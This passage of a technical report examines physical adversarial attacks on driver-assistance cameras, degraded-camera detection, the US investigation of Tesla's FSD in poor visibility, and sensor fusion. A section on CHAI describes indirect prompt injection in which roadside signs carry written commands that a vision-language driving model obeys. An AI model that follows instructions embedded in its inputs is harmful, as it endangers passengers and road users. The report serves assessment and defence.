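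Two later experiments used production systems. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled a commercial car's sign recognition in real driving conditions, and claims that this was the first physical attack to do so. In *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), the security company McAfee reported that a small piece of tape on a 35 mph sign made the camera in a 2016 Tesla read it as 85 mph, and the car began to accelerate under cruise control. Most sign experiments do not show an effect on the car's speed. The Tesla's camera was an old model, and a newer one from the same supplier, Mobileye, did not make the error in McAfee's limited tests.

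### False lane lines and road patches

To misdirect a car's steering, an attacker has to bend the lane line the car detects rather than change how it classifies an object. In *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), Tencent Keen Security Lab used white stickers to make a Tesla follow a false lane. Sato and colleagues point out that the stickers were on a stretch of road without lane lines, where lane centring was not designed to work.

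Sato and colleagues attacked openpilot, the open-source lane-centring system described earlier, on roads with lane lines, using a pattern that looked like a dirty road repair and left the real lines visible. The software limits how fast the steering can turn, so even an extreme steering decision based on one misread image moves the car at most 0.3 mm sideways at 45 mph before the next image. The pattern must therefore keep working as the car's movement changes the view, and the researchers accounted for that movement when they optimised the pattern.

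They counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as a driver's average reaction time. They ran four kinds of test:

| Test | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded drives, 80 scenarios | 97.5% success with the least visible patch, in 0.9 s on average; 100% with more visible ones | Patch added to the images by computer |
| Printed scale model of the road | Steering command of 24.5° to the left, against 0.9° to the right without the patch | No moving car |
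| Driving simulator, 18 starting positions on each of two roads | Hit a barrier or an oncoming truck every time | Simulated images and vehicle |
| Toyota Camry at 28 mph, 10 runs | Hit cardboard boxes beside the lane every time | Error inserted in the software, with no patch on the road |

The first three tests are good evidence that the pattern can mislead this lane detector, including after printing and under 12 lighting conditions. The Camry test shows what happens once the detector is misled. Nobody in this study drove a real car over a real patch, so the full sequence is still an inference, although the tests support each part of it.

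The Camry's lane departure warning did not sound because it relied on the same corrupted lane detection. Forward collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average only 0.46 seconds before impact. AEB never braked. Sato and colleagues attribute this to cautious settings that avoid false braking. Another possible reason is that the obstacles were cardboard boxes and half the impacts were with the side of the car. The result is therefore weak evidence about how AEB would respond when a car drifts towards a truck.

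Drivers can see the patch, but this adds little protection to a system that relies on them to take over. In a survey of 100 people, fewer than 25% chose to take over before the patch took effect, even with its most visible version.

### Projected phantoms

Some attacks need no optimisation. In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, and a Tesla Model X braked for it. In another experiment, they showed a road sign for a fraction of a second in an advertisement on an electronic billboard, and the Tesla stopped in the road. The same methods caused false notifications in a Mobileye 630, an add-on device that warns the driver but does not brake.

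The classifier was arguably right in these experiments, since the image did show a pedestrian or a sign. The error was treating a flat picture as a solid object. Retraining the network to resist optimised patterns would not fix this, so an assessor should test for phantoms separately.

### What tracking changes

Waiting for several images before acting makes it harder to fake an object, as calculated earlier. Tracking also makes it harder to hide a real one, because the track continues for a while after detections stop. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) studied a common design in which the software starts a track after H detections in a row and deletes it after R misses in a row. At 30 images a second, the recommended values are H = 6 and R = 60.

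A hiding attack has to succeed in 60 consecutive images to erase an existing track. Jia and colleagues put the required success rate at over 98% per image. If success in each image were independent, even a 98% rate would give only a 30% chance of 60 successes in a row (0.98⁶⁰), and a 90% chance would require a rate of about 99.8%. Independence is a poor assumption for a fixed pattern, however, because a pattern that works at one distance will probably keep working for the next few images.

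They also found a way to mislead the tracker. The pattern erases the box around a car and makes the detector output a similar box slightly to one side. The tracker matches this box to the same car and calculates a false sideways speed. When correct detections return, they may be too far from the predicted position to match, so the software has to start a new track.

On 20 recorded clips, misleading the detector in three consecutive images was enough to separate a vehicle from its track nearly every time. An attack that only erased the vehicle's box in that few images succeeded at most 25% of the time. The false track can persist for R images, or two seconds, and may make the camera car brake for a parked vehicle that seems to be pulling out. The real vehicle is missing for H images, or 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 80 km/h travels 4.4 m. If the car starts braking 4.4 m too late and would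 otherwise have only just stopped in time, the earlier formula gives an impact at 30 km/h.

The researchers tested one detector and one family of trackers on recordings they had altered by computer. The results show that tracking is not a general defence, because its error correction can prolong a brief mistake. The tests did not establish that a printed pattern could shift the box precisely enough on a moving car.

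### From a fooled detector to a car that does not stop

In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether published attacks on stop signs would make a car run the sign. They printed the altered signs, filmed them beside a real road from 45 m down to 4 m, and measured how often each detector found them at each distance. They then fed those detection rates into a driving simulator with a tracker, a path planner and speed control.

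Across the five combinations of attack and detector, the attack fooled the detector in about 45% of images on average. None caused a violation at 25, 30 or 35 mph, because the car had always started tracking the sign before it reached its braking distance.

The success rates per image also overstate the attack's effect. The highest was 71%, but the published detection rates show that the same detector missed the unaltered sign 66% of the time over the same distances. It could not detect any stop sign beyond about 20 m. An assessor should always ask for the result with the unaltered object at each distance, because otherwise misses caused by the detector's ordinary limits are counted as successful attacks.

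Wang and colleagues traced the failure partly to the views used in the optimisation. Earlier attackers had given equal weight to every size of the sign in the image, but an approaching car records more images in which the sign is small. With the camera from the earlier examples, a sign 0.75 m wide grows from 19 to 25 pixels between 40 m and 30 m, and from 38 to 75 pixels between 20 m and 10 m. A car moving at constant speed records the same number of images in both stretches. Weighting all sizes equally gives the nearer stretch six times as much weight, although by then it may be too late to stop. In general, the number of images at each size is proportional to 1 ÷ size².

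They corrected the weighting and concentrated on the distances at which a detection still affects braking. This raised the violation rate to about 70% on average. They did the same with an earlier pattern worn by a pedestrian. These are the simulated results for the newest detector they attacked, YOLOv5, with ten runs for each figure:

| Speed | Ran the stop sign, original attack | Ran the stop sign, redesigned | Hit the pedestrian, original attack | Hit the pedestrian, redesigned |
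|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0% | 10% | 0% | 70% |
| 30 mph | 0% | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| 35 mph | 0% | 100% | 60% | 90% |

A faster car has to start braking further away, where the object looks smaller and the patterns tend to work better. A car that brakes more gently also has to start earlier. At 35 mph, lowering the assumed maximum braking from 6 m/s² to 3.4 m/s² increased the braking distance from about 20 m to 36 m, and raised the violation rate under the original stop-sign attack from 0% to as much as 50%.

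The study is often cited for showing that an attack can fool a detector without affecting the car, which was true of the original stop-sign attacks. But the original pedestrian attack caused collisions in 47% of runs across three detectors, so attacks that earlier researchers had not tested on the whole system were not necessarily harmless. The simulator also dropped detections at random within each distance range. On a real road, misses probably cluster, so the tracker would lose an object more easily than in the simulation.

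### Tests on production cars

Manufacturers keep their networks secret, so outsiders usually have to develop patterns on public networks and then test whether the patterns also work on the manufacturers' cars. Wang, Xie and colleagues did this with four cars from model years 2023 and 2024 in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in February 2025. They said only that the cars were four of these five: Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

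The researchers applied three published hiding attacks, each developed on two public detectors, to stop signs and 25 mph signs. Not every car recognised both signs, which left 30 combinations of attack, detector, car and sign. The car displayed the correct sign in all three runs for 28 combinations, and the attack worked in all three runs for the other two. Both successful attacks were on the stop-sign function of the same car, whose speed-limit function resisted every attack. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers' transfer tests.

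Three failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about 70%, so three runs are too few to rule out an effect in any one combination. But all 84 runs of those 28 combinations failed, which is strong evidence that these patterns do not transfer widely. The runs took place in sunshine at 5 mph, which gave each car far longer to detect the sign than it would have on the road. The test counted a missing symbol on the driver's display as a success and did not measure braking.

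The researchers estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That figure is too high because it counts all sales by five brands, while they tested only four models, each from a different brand. An assessor can learn more from the car that failed, because its weakness was specific to one function and would not have appeared in a test of speed-limit signs or of another brand.

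### How sign memory favours invented signs

Wang and colleagues also found that three of the four cars stored signs by location. They showed a stationary car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. The three cars still treated the sign as present. Ordinary tracking typically keeps an object for less than three seconds.

To hide a sign from such a car, the attack must succeed in every period long enough for the car to memorise it. To invent one, it needs to succeed only once. If the approach contains m such periods, and hᵢ and aᵢ are the chances of hiding and inventing the sign in period i,

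chance of hiding = h₁ × h₂ × … × hₘ

chance of inventing = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × … × (1 − aₘ)

With five periods and the same chance in each, the results are:

| Chance in each period | Hidden throughout | Invented at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 80% | 33% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 77% | Almost 100% |

Wang and colleagues applied this to measurements on public detectors. In white-box tests, the success rate of Eykholt and colleagues' method fell from an average of 57% per image to an estimated 7% for the car's whole approach. The rates for two later hiding methods fell from 87% to 45% and from 48% to 5%. The estimate was 64% for making a detector report a nonexistent stop sign using a pattern developed on another network, compared with 12% for the same research group's method of hiding a real one.

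Multiplying the chances assumes that the periods are independent, which exaggerates the difference if success in one period makes success in the next more likely. The researchers suggest that memory may be a major reason why the attacks on production cars failed. But in their tests, the one car without memory resisted all six attacks and the car that was fooled had memory, so differences between the networks probably matter more.

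The calculation is still useful for planning tests. A car's memory of signs makes it easier to trick the car into detecting a sign that isn't there, but on the four cars the researchers tried only attacks that hide real signs. They also did not examine whether the cars remember pedestrians or vehicles in the same way, so the result should not be assumed to apply to AEB.

### Written text that misleads vision-language models

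Attackers can also exploit the ability of vision-language driving systems to read text. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put signs with written instructions in the camera's view. The system should treat the text as part of the scene but may follow it as a command. Security researchers call this attack indirect prompt injection.

The attacker in this study cannot see inside the model but can query it and observe its answers, and knows its task and standing instructions. An automated search varies the sign's wording and look, and tests the sign on several images of a scene so that it will also work on new ones. The search matters because a simple sign often fails. In one example, the driving system correctly stopped for pedestrians despite a sign with an instruction to proceed, but drove on when the researchers changed only the sign's colours.

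The attack succeeded in 81.8% of attempts on DriveLM, a research system that answers a chain of questions about the scene before choosing an action. On a real robotic vehicle, it succeeded in at least 87% of attempts. It also worked with commands in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, so filtering out English commands would not be enough to stop it.

The DriveLM figure counts wrong decisions by the model, but a separate AEB system might still stop the car. No comparable public result exists for a production car. The weakness still differs from those of a conventional detector, which cannot process written instructions. An assessor should therefore find out whether a language model influences the car's path and, if it does, test with both misleading text and ordinary roadside text, such as advertisements and slogans on trucks.

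### Known crashes and cruder sabotage

No known public investigation has reliably attributed a road crash to an adversarial input. This suggests that such attacks are rare, but some may have gone unrecognized. An attacker can remove a sign or switch off a projector afterwards, and if the car has not stored its camera images, the crash may look like an ordinary missed detection.

The effort involved is probably one reason. For the road patch, an attacker would need the car's software, recordings of the chosen road, a long optimisation and time to work in a traffic lane without arousing suspicion. Someone who only wants to cause a crash could more easily cover a stop sign or leave debris on the road, which requires no knowledge of neural networks and endangers cars of every make.

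Optimised patterns do have some advantages for an attacker. Human drivers may notice nothing wrong, and the same pattern might work on every car with the same software. Optimised patterns can also succeed where crude changes fail. Sato and colleagues compared their patch with a false lane line painted in the same area of a marked lane. With the largest area, the patch succeeded in 100% of scenarios and the painted line in 54%. With the smallest area, the patch succeeded in 66% and the painted line in 2.5%.

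The tape, the white stickers and the projected pedestrian fall between the two because they needed little or no optimisation. They also most closely resemble things that occur by accident. A damaged sign, spilt paint or a life-size photograph of a person on the back of a van could cause the same errors without an attacker, so these tests deserve priority even if the assessor considers deliberate attacks unlikely.

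## Detecting a degraded camera and warning the driver in time

A driver who knows that fog or low sun has shortened the camera's range can slow down or take over. Degradation detection software checks whether the camera's image is still good enough to rely on. It can check for dirt on the glass, estimate visibility, monitor the network's output, or compare the camera's data with another source, but each method misses some dangerous cases.

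### Dirt and blockage

A mark on the glass stays in the same place in the image while the road scene moves. Software can therefore divide the image into tiles and look for any that stay blurred or unchanged while the car is moving. Developers can also train a neural network on images from clean, dirty and covered lenses.

These methods detect mud better than a thin, even film of condensation, because the scene still moves behind the film. Like mud, a clear sky or an unlit road hardly changes in the image, so it may cause a false alarm. Software that reports a blockage only when it covers 5% of the image would also ignore a smear a hundred times as large as a pedestrian 42 m away. In the camera from the earlier examples, that pedestrian covers about 40 by 12 pixels, or 0.04% of the 1,280 by 960 image.

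Tesla's Actually Smart Summon lets a user move the car a short distance with a phone app. NHTSA's *Actually Smart Summon sessions resulting in low-speed impacts* (2026) describes two crashes in which snow partly or fully covered the forward cameras and the system did not detect the blockage. The cars hit parked vehicles. The app showed the obstructed view, but neither user stopped the car.

Tesla released two software updates on 15 January 2025 to improve blockage detection, and two more on 20 and 30 January to reduce missed blockages caused by snow or condensation. NHTSA closed the inquiry in April 2026 because incidents were rare and minor, with 97 crashes and no reported injuries in millions of sessions. The agency said that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no defect exists. Its summary does not include miss rates from before or after the updates, so the size of the improvement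 is unknown.

### Estimating visibility

A clean camera can still be looking into fog. Software can estimate visibility from how quickly things fade with distance. By the fog formula given earlier, the difference in brightness between white paint and dark asphalt shrinks in proportion to exp(−βd). If the difference is B₁ at distance d₁ and B₂ at distance d₂, then

β = ln(B₁ ÷ B₂) ÷ (d₂ − d₁)

Suppose the paint is 80 units brighter than the asphalt at 15 m and 30 units brighter at 35 m. Then β is ln(80 ÷ 30) ÷ 20 = 0.049 per metre, and visibility, about 3 ÷ β, is 61 m. The calculation works on an empty road, so the software can warn the driver before any vehicle or pedestrian comes into view.

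The formula assumes that the paint and the lighting are the same at both distances. If the farther paint is so worn that it stands out only half as much, the formula gives a visibility of 87 m even in perfectly clear air. At night, headlights light the nearer paint more strongly, which causes the same kind of error unless the software corrects for it.

The estimate also applies only to the stretch of road the software measured. It may miss a dust cloud 200 m ahead, or low sun that hides a distant car while the nearer lane lines remain clear.

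### When the network is confident and wrong

Software can also monitor the detector's confidence scores and raise an alarm when they fall or fluctuate. This might have worked in Feldman and colleagues' tests, where flashing emergency lights made the scores rise and fall. But a detector gives no score for an object it misses completely, so a stopped truck hidden by fog can produce the same empty list of detections as an empty road in clear air.

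A wrong answer can also score highly. Many classifiers calculate their scores from the differences between raw outputs. With two classes and raw outputs a and b,

score of the first class = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(b − a))

Outputs of 6 and 2 give a score of 98%. The formula doesn't measure whether the image resembles the training data, so an unfamiliar object that produces outputs of 6 and 2 also scores 98%.

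Out-of-distribution measures are meant to detect unfamiliar images. In one approach, the software compares the network's internal values for a new image with those for the training images, and raises an alarm if they are far apart. In another, it runs several separately trained networks and treats disagreement among them as a sign that the image may be unfamiliar.

Both methods can fail when the network is confident and wrong. A washed-out image of a truck may produce almost the same internal values as a familiar image of an empty road, and several networks trained on the same data may make the same mistake. Adding foggy images to the training data usually helps the network detect objects, but it also makes fog familiar and so less likely to trigger this alarm, even though the camera still cannot see far through it.

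Comparing the camera's output with another source can reveal such errors. If radar detects an object 80 m ahead in the lane and the camera does not, at least one of them is wrong. If the camera normally detects mapped road signs from 100 m away but now detects them only from 40 m, visibility has probably fallen.

Comparing sources is useful only if they fail for different reasons. Two cameras behind the same dirty windscreen may both miss a truck, so their outputs match. Maps go out of date, and signs 500 m apart allow only one check every 16 seconds at 110 km/h, which is too slow to detect a sudden fog bank in time.

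### Why the warning cannot wait for an obstacle

At 110 km/h with 60 m visibility, an obstacle appears about 2 seconds before impact. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react has 14 m left to brake and, decelerating at 8 m/s², hits the obstacle at 96 km/h. Even if AEB detects the obstacle immediately and brakes after the half-second delay assumed earlier, the car hits it at 53 km/h. The system must therefore judge the visibility and warn the driver before any obstacle appears.

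The visibility also determines how fast the car can safely go. If D is the distance at which an obstacle appears, t the reaction time and a the deceleration, solving the stopping-distance formula for speed gives

highest safe speed = √(a²t² + 2aD) − at

With D at 60 m, t at 1.5 seconds and a at 8 m/s², this is 21.2 m/s, or 76 km/h. The table gives the result for other values, in km/h on a dry road:

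| Obstacle appears at | 0.5 s (AEB) | 1.5 s | 2.5 s | 5 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 66 | 47 | 35 | 20 |
| 60 m | 98 | 76 | 61 | 38 |
| 100 m | 130 | 107 | 89 | 60 |
| 150 m | 163 | 138 | 118 | 84 |

A detector may pick up an obstacle later than the visibility figure suggests, because visibility is the distance at which only 5% of the contrast remains. In fog with 60 m visibility, the detector from the earlier example, which needs a contrast of 10%, would not detect a coat with an original contrast of 50% until it was 32 m away. The safe speed for a driver who depends on that detector is 49 km/h.

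Ideally, the warning comes before the car enters the fog. Slowing gently from 110 to 76 km/h, at 3 m/s², takes 3.1 seconds and 81 m. If the driver takes 1.5 seconds to react, the alert has to sound about 126 m before the fog begins.

### How long drivers take to respond

Takeover time is the interval between an alert and the driver's first effective braking or steering. The 1.5 seconds used above suits a driver already watching the road. The longer times cited earlier, from 2.5 seconds to tens of seconds, are assumptions and general ranges rather than measurements.

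A driver who responds slowly needs far more warning than an average one. At 110 km/h, the car travels 76 m in 2.5 seconds and 306 m in 10 seconds. An assessor who asks the manufacturer for measured response times should ask for the time within which nearly all drivers respond, because an average could hide the drivers most likely to crash.

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) is a partial automation system, so the driver must supervise it constantly. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation, wrote to Tesla about a function that she feared might encourage drowsy drivers to use FSD. She pointed out that Tesla's manuals require drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel.

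A crash in Fairfield, California, on 13 October 2026 illustrates the concern. According to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), the driver of a Tesla that hit a parked patrol car reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with FSD on. Investigators have not confirmed that FSD was active, and nobody has established that poor visibility contributed.

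### The US investigation of Full Self-Driving

Tesla's FSD relies only on cameras to detect the road and traffic. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021. It also sent a degradation detection system to new and existing cars in a software update.

NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation, PE24031, on 17 October 2024 after identifying four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust with Tesla's FSD engaged, including one that killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 it had counted nine crashes, with one death and one injury, according to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It learned of two from Tesla and the other seven from media reports or the crash reports that companies must file under a federal order, rather than from owners' complaints.

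In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, FSD either did not detect common conditions that impaired its cameras or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers revealed additional crashes in similar conditions, in which FSD detected no problem or gave the driver too little time to react. In each of these additional crashes, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA's wording leaves it unclear whether FSD did so in all nine crashes.

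The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it under the federal order seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the degradation detection system the next day. NHTSA gives the dates but does not claim that the report prompted the update. In March 2026, the agency still did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

Tesla analysed the nine crashes and told NHTSA that the update might have affected three of them had it been installed at the time. "Affected" need not mean prevented. The analysis also implies that the update, which was begun after the fatal crash, would probably have made no difference in the other six.

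The true number of crashes may be higher. Tesla said that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period. Nine is therefore the number of known cases and cannot be used to calculate a crash rate.

On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, and widened it from about 2.4 million vehicles to 3.2 million. In the opening document, NHTSA raises concerns about both the original detection system and the updated version, and lists six more recent incidents for analysis. An engineering analysis typically comes before a potential recall (Insurance Journal, *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates*, 2026), but it is not a finding that a defect exists.

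### Tesla's photon-counting claim

On an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla said that it had developed "direct photon-counting" and that this eliminates camera degradation in glare. Tesla has released few technical details, but the name suggests that the network receives the sensor's raw light readings instead of a processed picture.

Raw readings could help, because image processing can discard faint differences in brightness. But they cannot restore detail in a saturated pixel or remove the random variation that scattered light adds. Suppose a dark coat gives 50 photons per pixel and the wall behind it gives 100. The difference of 50 is about four times its random variation of 12 (√150). If scattered sunlight adds 400 photons to both, the difference is still 50 but its variation rises to 31 (√950), so the coat is much harder to distinguish. The claim that the method eliminates degradation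 therefore needs test results, especially for fog and dust, which also block light from the object.

Most of Tesla's case to NHTSA is not public. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) covered the marked parts of its first answers. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for all of a later response, so no public version exists. Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* reports that nearly all of the 55 documents on the agency's case page were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's redaction requests.

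### The letter of July 2026

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 further requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) says that drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that they were responsible for intervening. The letter concerns conditions the car cannot clear, such as fog, dust and glare. It treats general rain and darkness differently because wipers and headlights may deal with them.

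It counts a crash if FSD was engaged at any time in the 15 seconds before the crash began, so a crash still counts if the system handed control back to the driver a few seconds before impact. At 110 km/h, a car travels 458 m in 15 seconds.

In several requests, NHTSA asks for the numbers needed for the timing calculation above: how long the system takes to detect that something is obscuring the view, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how long after the alert it disengages. NHTSA also asks whether the car brakes or steers at or before disengagement, and which conditions the system cannot detect. If detection takes 1 second, the alert another 0.5 seconds and the driver's response 2.5 seconds, a car at 110 km/h travels 122 m in those 4 seconds.

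For clear air, fog, smoke and glare, the letter asks for the maximum distances at which the system can detect and classify an object, and how accurately it measures relative speed. Detection and classification need separate figures because braking may depend on the object's class. If the system detects a stationary vehicle at 80 m but cannot classify it until 40 m, a car travelling at 110 km/h has only 1.3 seconds left before reaching it.

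NHTSA also asks about two pieces of software that Tesla calls Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. It asks for their thresholds, the numbers of correct alarms, false alarms and misses, and the number of training and test images with fog, glare or dust. An overall success rate would not be enough, because if 1,000 of a million test images show fog, software that misses all the fog but gets every other image right still scores 99.9%.

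NHTSA also asks Tesla about updates since April 2023 that reduced false braking or slowing in poor visibility. It asks what trade-offs these updates involved, such as more missed detections.

NHTSA's questions about alerts cover their colour, size, sound and duration, and whether the driver can dismiss them. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, and NHTSA wants the reasons and any safety tests. A driver who is watching the road, as the system requires, can easily miss a silent message on a screen.

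Tesla's reasons are not public, but frequent false alarms could be one. Suppose visibility is poor in 1% of driving minutes, and the software alerts the driver in 95% of those minutes and in 2% of the good ones. In 10,000 minutes it gives 95 correct alerts and 198 false ones, so about two-thirds are false. Drivers may learn to ignore such an alert. Making it quieter annoys them less but also makes the correct alerts easier to miss.

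Tesla had already submitted a document called "Radar Saves Us" during the preliminary evaluation. NHTSA describes it as particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system and to changes in degradation detection, and now asks for the related emails, meeting notes, test records and data. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* argues that the document almost certainly shows radar detecting things that cameras miss. The title alone is weak evidence for this, and the article concedes that the document's contents are unknown.

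NHTSA also asks for driver reaction times and for Tesla's assessment of how well customers understand FSD's limits. It lists 15 public statements by Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Tesla wrote that "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions".

Tesla originally had until 12 August 2026 to answer all of NHTSA's requests. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us", the individual crashes and the design of the alerts. The answers on time intervals, detection distances, the change of colour and driver reaction times were still due in August. By early December 2026, no public version of the answers had appeared, nor had a recall or a decision to close the case.

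Tesla has begun releasing version 15 of FSD. *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, an article in the Turkish newspaper Sözcü, reports that this version adjusts speed better to bad weather, has a quiet mode with fewer visual and audible notifications, and monitors the driver's attention less strictly in its faster driving profiles. It is unclear whether quiet mode affects visibility alerts, so results from older versions may not apply to the alerts drivers now receive.

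### What the car can do about a degraded image

| Response | Benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Warn | The driver can slow down or take over | The driver may not notice or may respond late |
| Slow down | The car needs less distance to stop | Following traffic may not expect it |
| Restrict functions | The car avoids manoeuvres that need the affected camera | It keeps driving on the remaining images |
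| Hand over | The car stops relying on a poor image | The driver may not be ready, or may see no better |
| Stop | The car no longer approaches hidden hazards | It becomes a hazard to traffic behind |

The best response to a degraded camera depends partly on the cause. If mud covers only the camera, the driver can still see clearly, so handing over control makes sense. Fog also shortens the driver's view, so a handover at an unchanged 110 km/h leaves the driver in almost the same danger. In that case, the car should start slowing when it gives the alert, without waiting for the driver to respond.

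The system also needs to keep steering until the driver has taken over. If it switches off when the alert sounds and the driver takes 2.5 seconds to respond, a car at 110 km/h travels 76 m with nobody in control.

Stopping the car is a last resort for when the driver does not respond, and it is best done off the traffic lanes. If the car stops in its lane in 60 m visibility, even an attentive driver approaching at 110 km/h would hit it at 96 km/h, as calculated above.

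A UN steering regulation requires a car to alert the driver and block automatic lane changes when it detects a blinded camera. Tesla issued a recall because some of its cars did not always do this. According to *Update Vehicle Software to Enable B-Pillar Blindness Detection*, the network that detects blindness ran on the camera in the pillar between the side doors only when FSD was switched on, so a driver using only the simpler Autosteer functions got neither the alert nor the block if that camera was blinded.

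Tesla fixed this with a software update and argued that overlapping views from other cameras had kept lane changes safe. The fault would not have appeared in a test with FSD on. An assessor should therefore cover each camera in turn and repeat the test in every driving mode that uses that camera.

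## Reducing the risk with other sensors, cross-checks and training

Warning the driver about a poor image helps only if the driver responds in time. Manufacturers can also make the car less dependent on that image by adding sensors that fail in different conditions, training the network on worse images, or checking its output before the car acts on it. These measures cost money, take computing time or cause extra false braking.

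### Where each sensor fails

| Sensor | Darkness and glare | Fog, rain and dirt | What it measures poorly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | Needs light; glare can hide objects | Loses contrast and range | Distance and speed |
| Radar | No effect | Fog has little effect; packed snow on the cover can block it | Shape; stationary objects near signs and bridges |
| Lidar | Works in darkness; direct sun adds noise | Range falls; droplets cause false echoes; dirt blocks the pulses | Colour and text |
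| Thermal camera | Needs no light; headlights hardly affect it | Range falls in thick fog; dirt blocks the view | Lane paint, signs and anything as warm as its background |

A thermal camera forms its image from the infrared radiation that objects emit because they are warm. It shows a pedestrian clearly on a cold night without headlights, but on a summer evening the asphalt may be close to skin temperature, leaving almost no contrast. Ordinary glass blocks this radiation, so the camera has to sit outside the windscreen, where it collects dirt.

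Like cameras, lidar works less well in fog, which scatters its near-infrared pulses much as it scatters visible light, and each pulse has to cross the fog twice. With β = 0.03 per metre, an echo from 42 m away returns with exp(−2 × 0.03 × 42) = 8% of its strength in clear air. Lidar can still outperform a camera in such fog because it can use arrival time to separate the object's echo from the fog's, but both lose range in thick fog. Radar's much longer waves pass through fog almost unchanged.

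### Merging data or merging decisions

*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three designs for sensor fusion. Early fusion combines raw data or simple features taken from it. Mid-level fusion first processes each sensor's data separately, then merges the results inside the network. Late fusion keeps the processing separate until near the output and often merges the sensors' decisions.

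Merging sensor data before detection preserves weak evidence. A faint shape in the image and a faint echo from the same place may together justify a detection that neither would justify alone. But a corrupted image also corrupts the merged data, and engineers usually have to retrain the network if they change a sensor. Merging each sensor's decisions instead lets an assessor test the sensors separately, but it loses weak evidence because each detector has already discarded everything below its threshold.

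A compromise is to merge confidence scores. In an earlier example, no threshold could accept a pedestrian who scored 0.45 and reject a bridge shadow that scored 0.50. Suppose the scores are accurate probabilities, and radar returns an echo from 80% of pedestrians and about 20% of shadows. The pedestrian's odds are 0.45 ÷ 0.55 = 0.82. An echo multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, giving 3.3, a probability of 77%. If the shadow returns no echo, its odds of 1 are multiplied by 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, giving 0.25, a probability of 20%. A threshold of 0.5 would then accept the pedestrian and reject the shadow.

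### The arithmetic of a second sensor

Suppose that the camera misses 2% of hazards, the radar misses 5%, and their failures are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a hazard, it misses only the hazards that both sensors miss:

0.02 × 0.05 = 0.1%

If it brakes only when both sensors report the hazard, it misses every hazard that at least one of them misses:

1 − 0.98 × 0.95 = 6.9%

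False activations change in the opposite direction. In the table, the camera wrongly reports a hazard for 1,000 of every million harmless objects, and the radar does so for 5,000.

| The car brakes when a hazard is reported by | Hazards missed | False activations per million harmless objects |
|---|---|---|
| The camera, with no radar | 2% | 1,000 |
| The radar, with no camera | 5% | 5,000 |
| Either sensor | 0.1% | 5,995 |
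| Both sensors | 6.9% | 5 |
| Any two of camera, radar and lidar | 0.24% | 11 |

The last row assumes that lidar performs as well as the camera. A vote among three sensors makes both kinds of error far rarer than they are with any single sensor, which no simple rule for two sensors achieves here.

Shared causes undo much of this benefit. Suppose that something such as packed snow blinds both camera and radar 1% of the time, and that the rates above hold for the other 99%. Braking on either sensor's report then misses

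0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 1.1%

That is eleven times as many missed hazards as before. Improving the radar so that it misses 1% instead of 5% would only reduce the combined miss rate to 1.02%, so the manufacturer would do better to deal with the snow. Shared causes also increase false braking. If a steel bridge and its shadow mislead both sensors for 100 in a million harmless objects, requiring the sensors to agree gives about 105 false activations per million instead of 5.

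An assessor should therefore ask how often the radar misses hazards that the camera has missed. If that figure is 30% instead of 5%, the either-sensor rule misses 0.6% of hazards instead of 0.1%. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below 0.1%, a test needs about 3,000 independent hazards, even if the two sensors never miss the same one.

### What happens when one input is corrupted

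The arithmetic assumes that an intact sensor can make up for a failed one, and many fusion networks do not work that way. Zhou and colleagues tested five camera-radar networks on the nuScenes driving dataset. They simulated eight ways of degrading the front camera's image and three ways of corrupting the radar data, one sensor at a time. The table gives the average precision of the two networks that detect objects:

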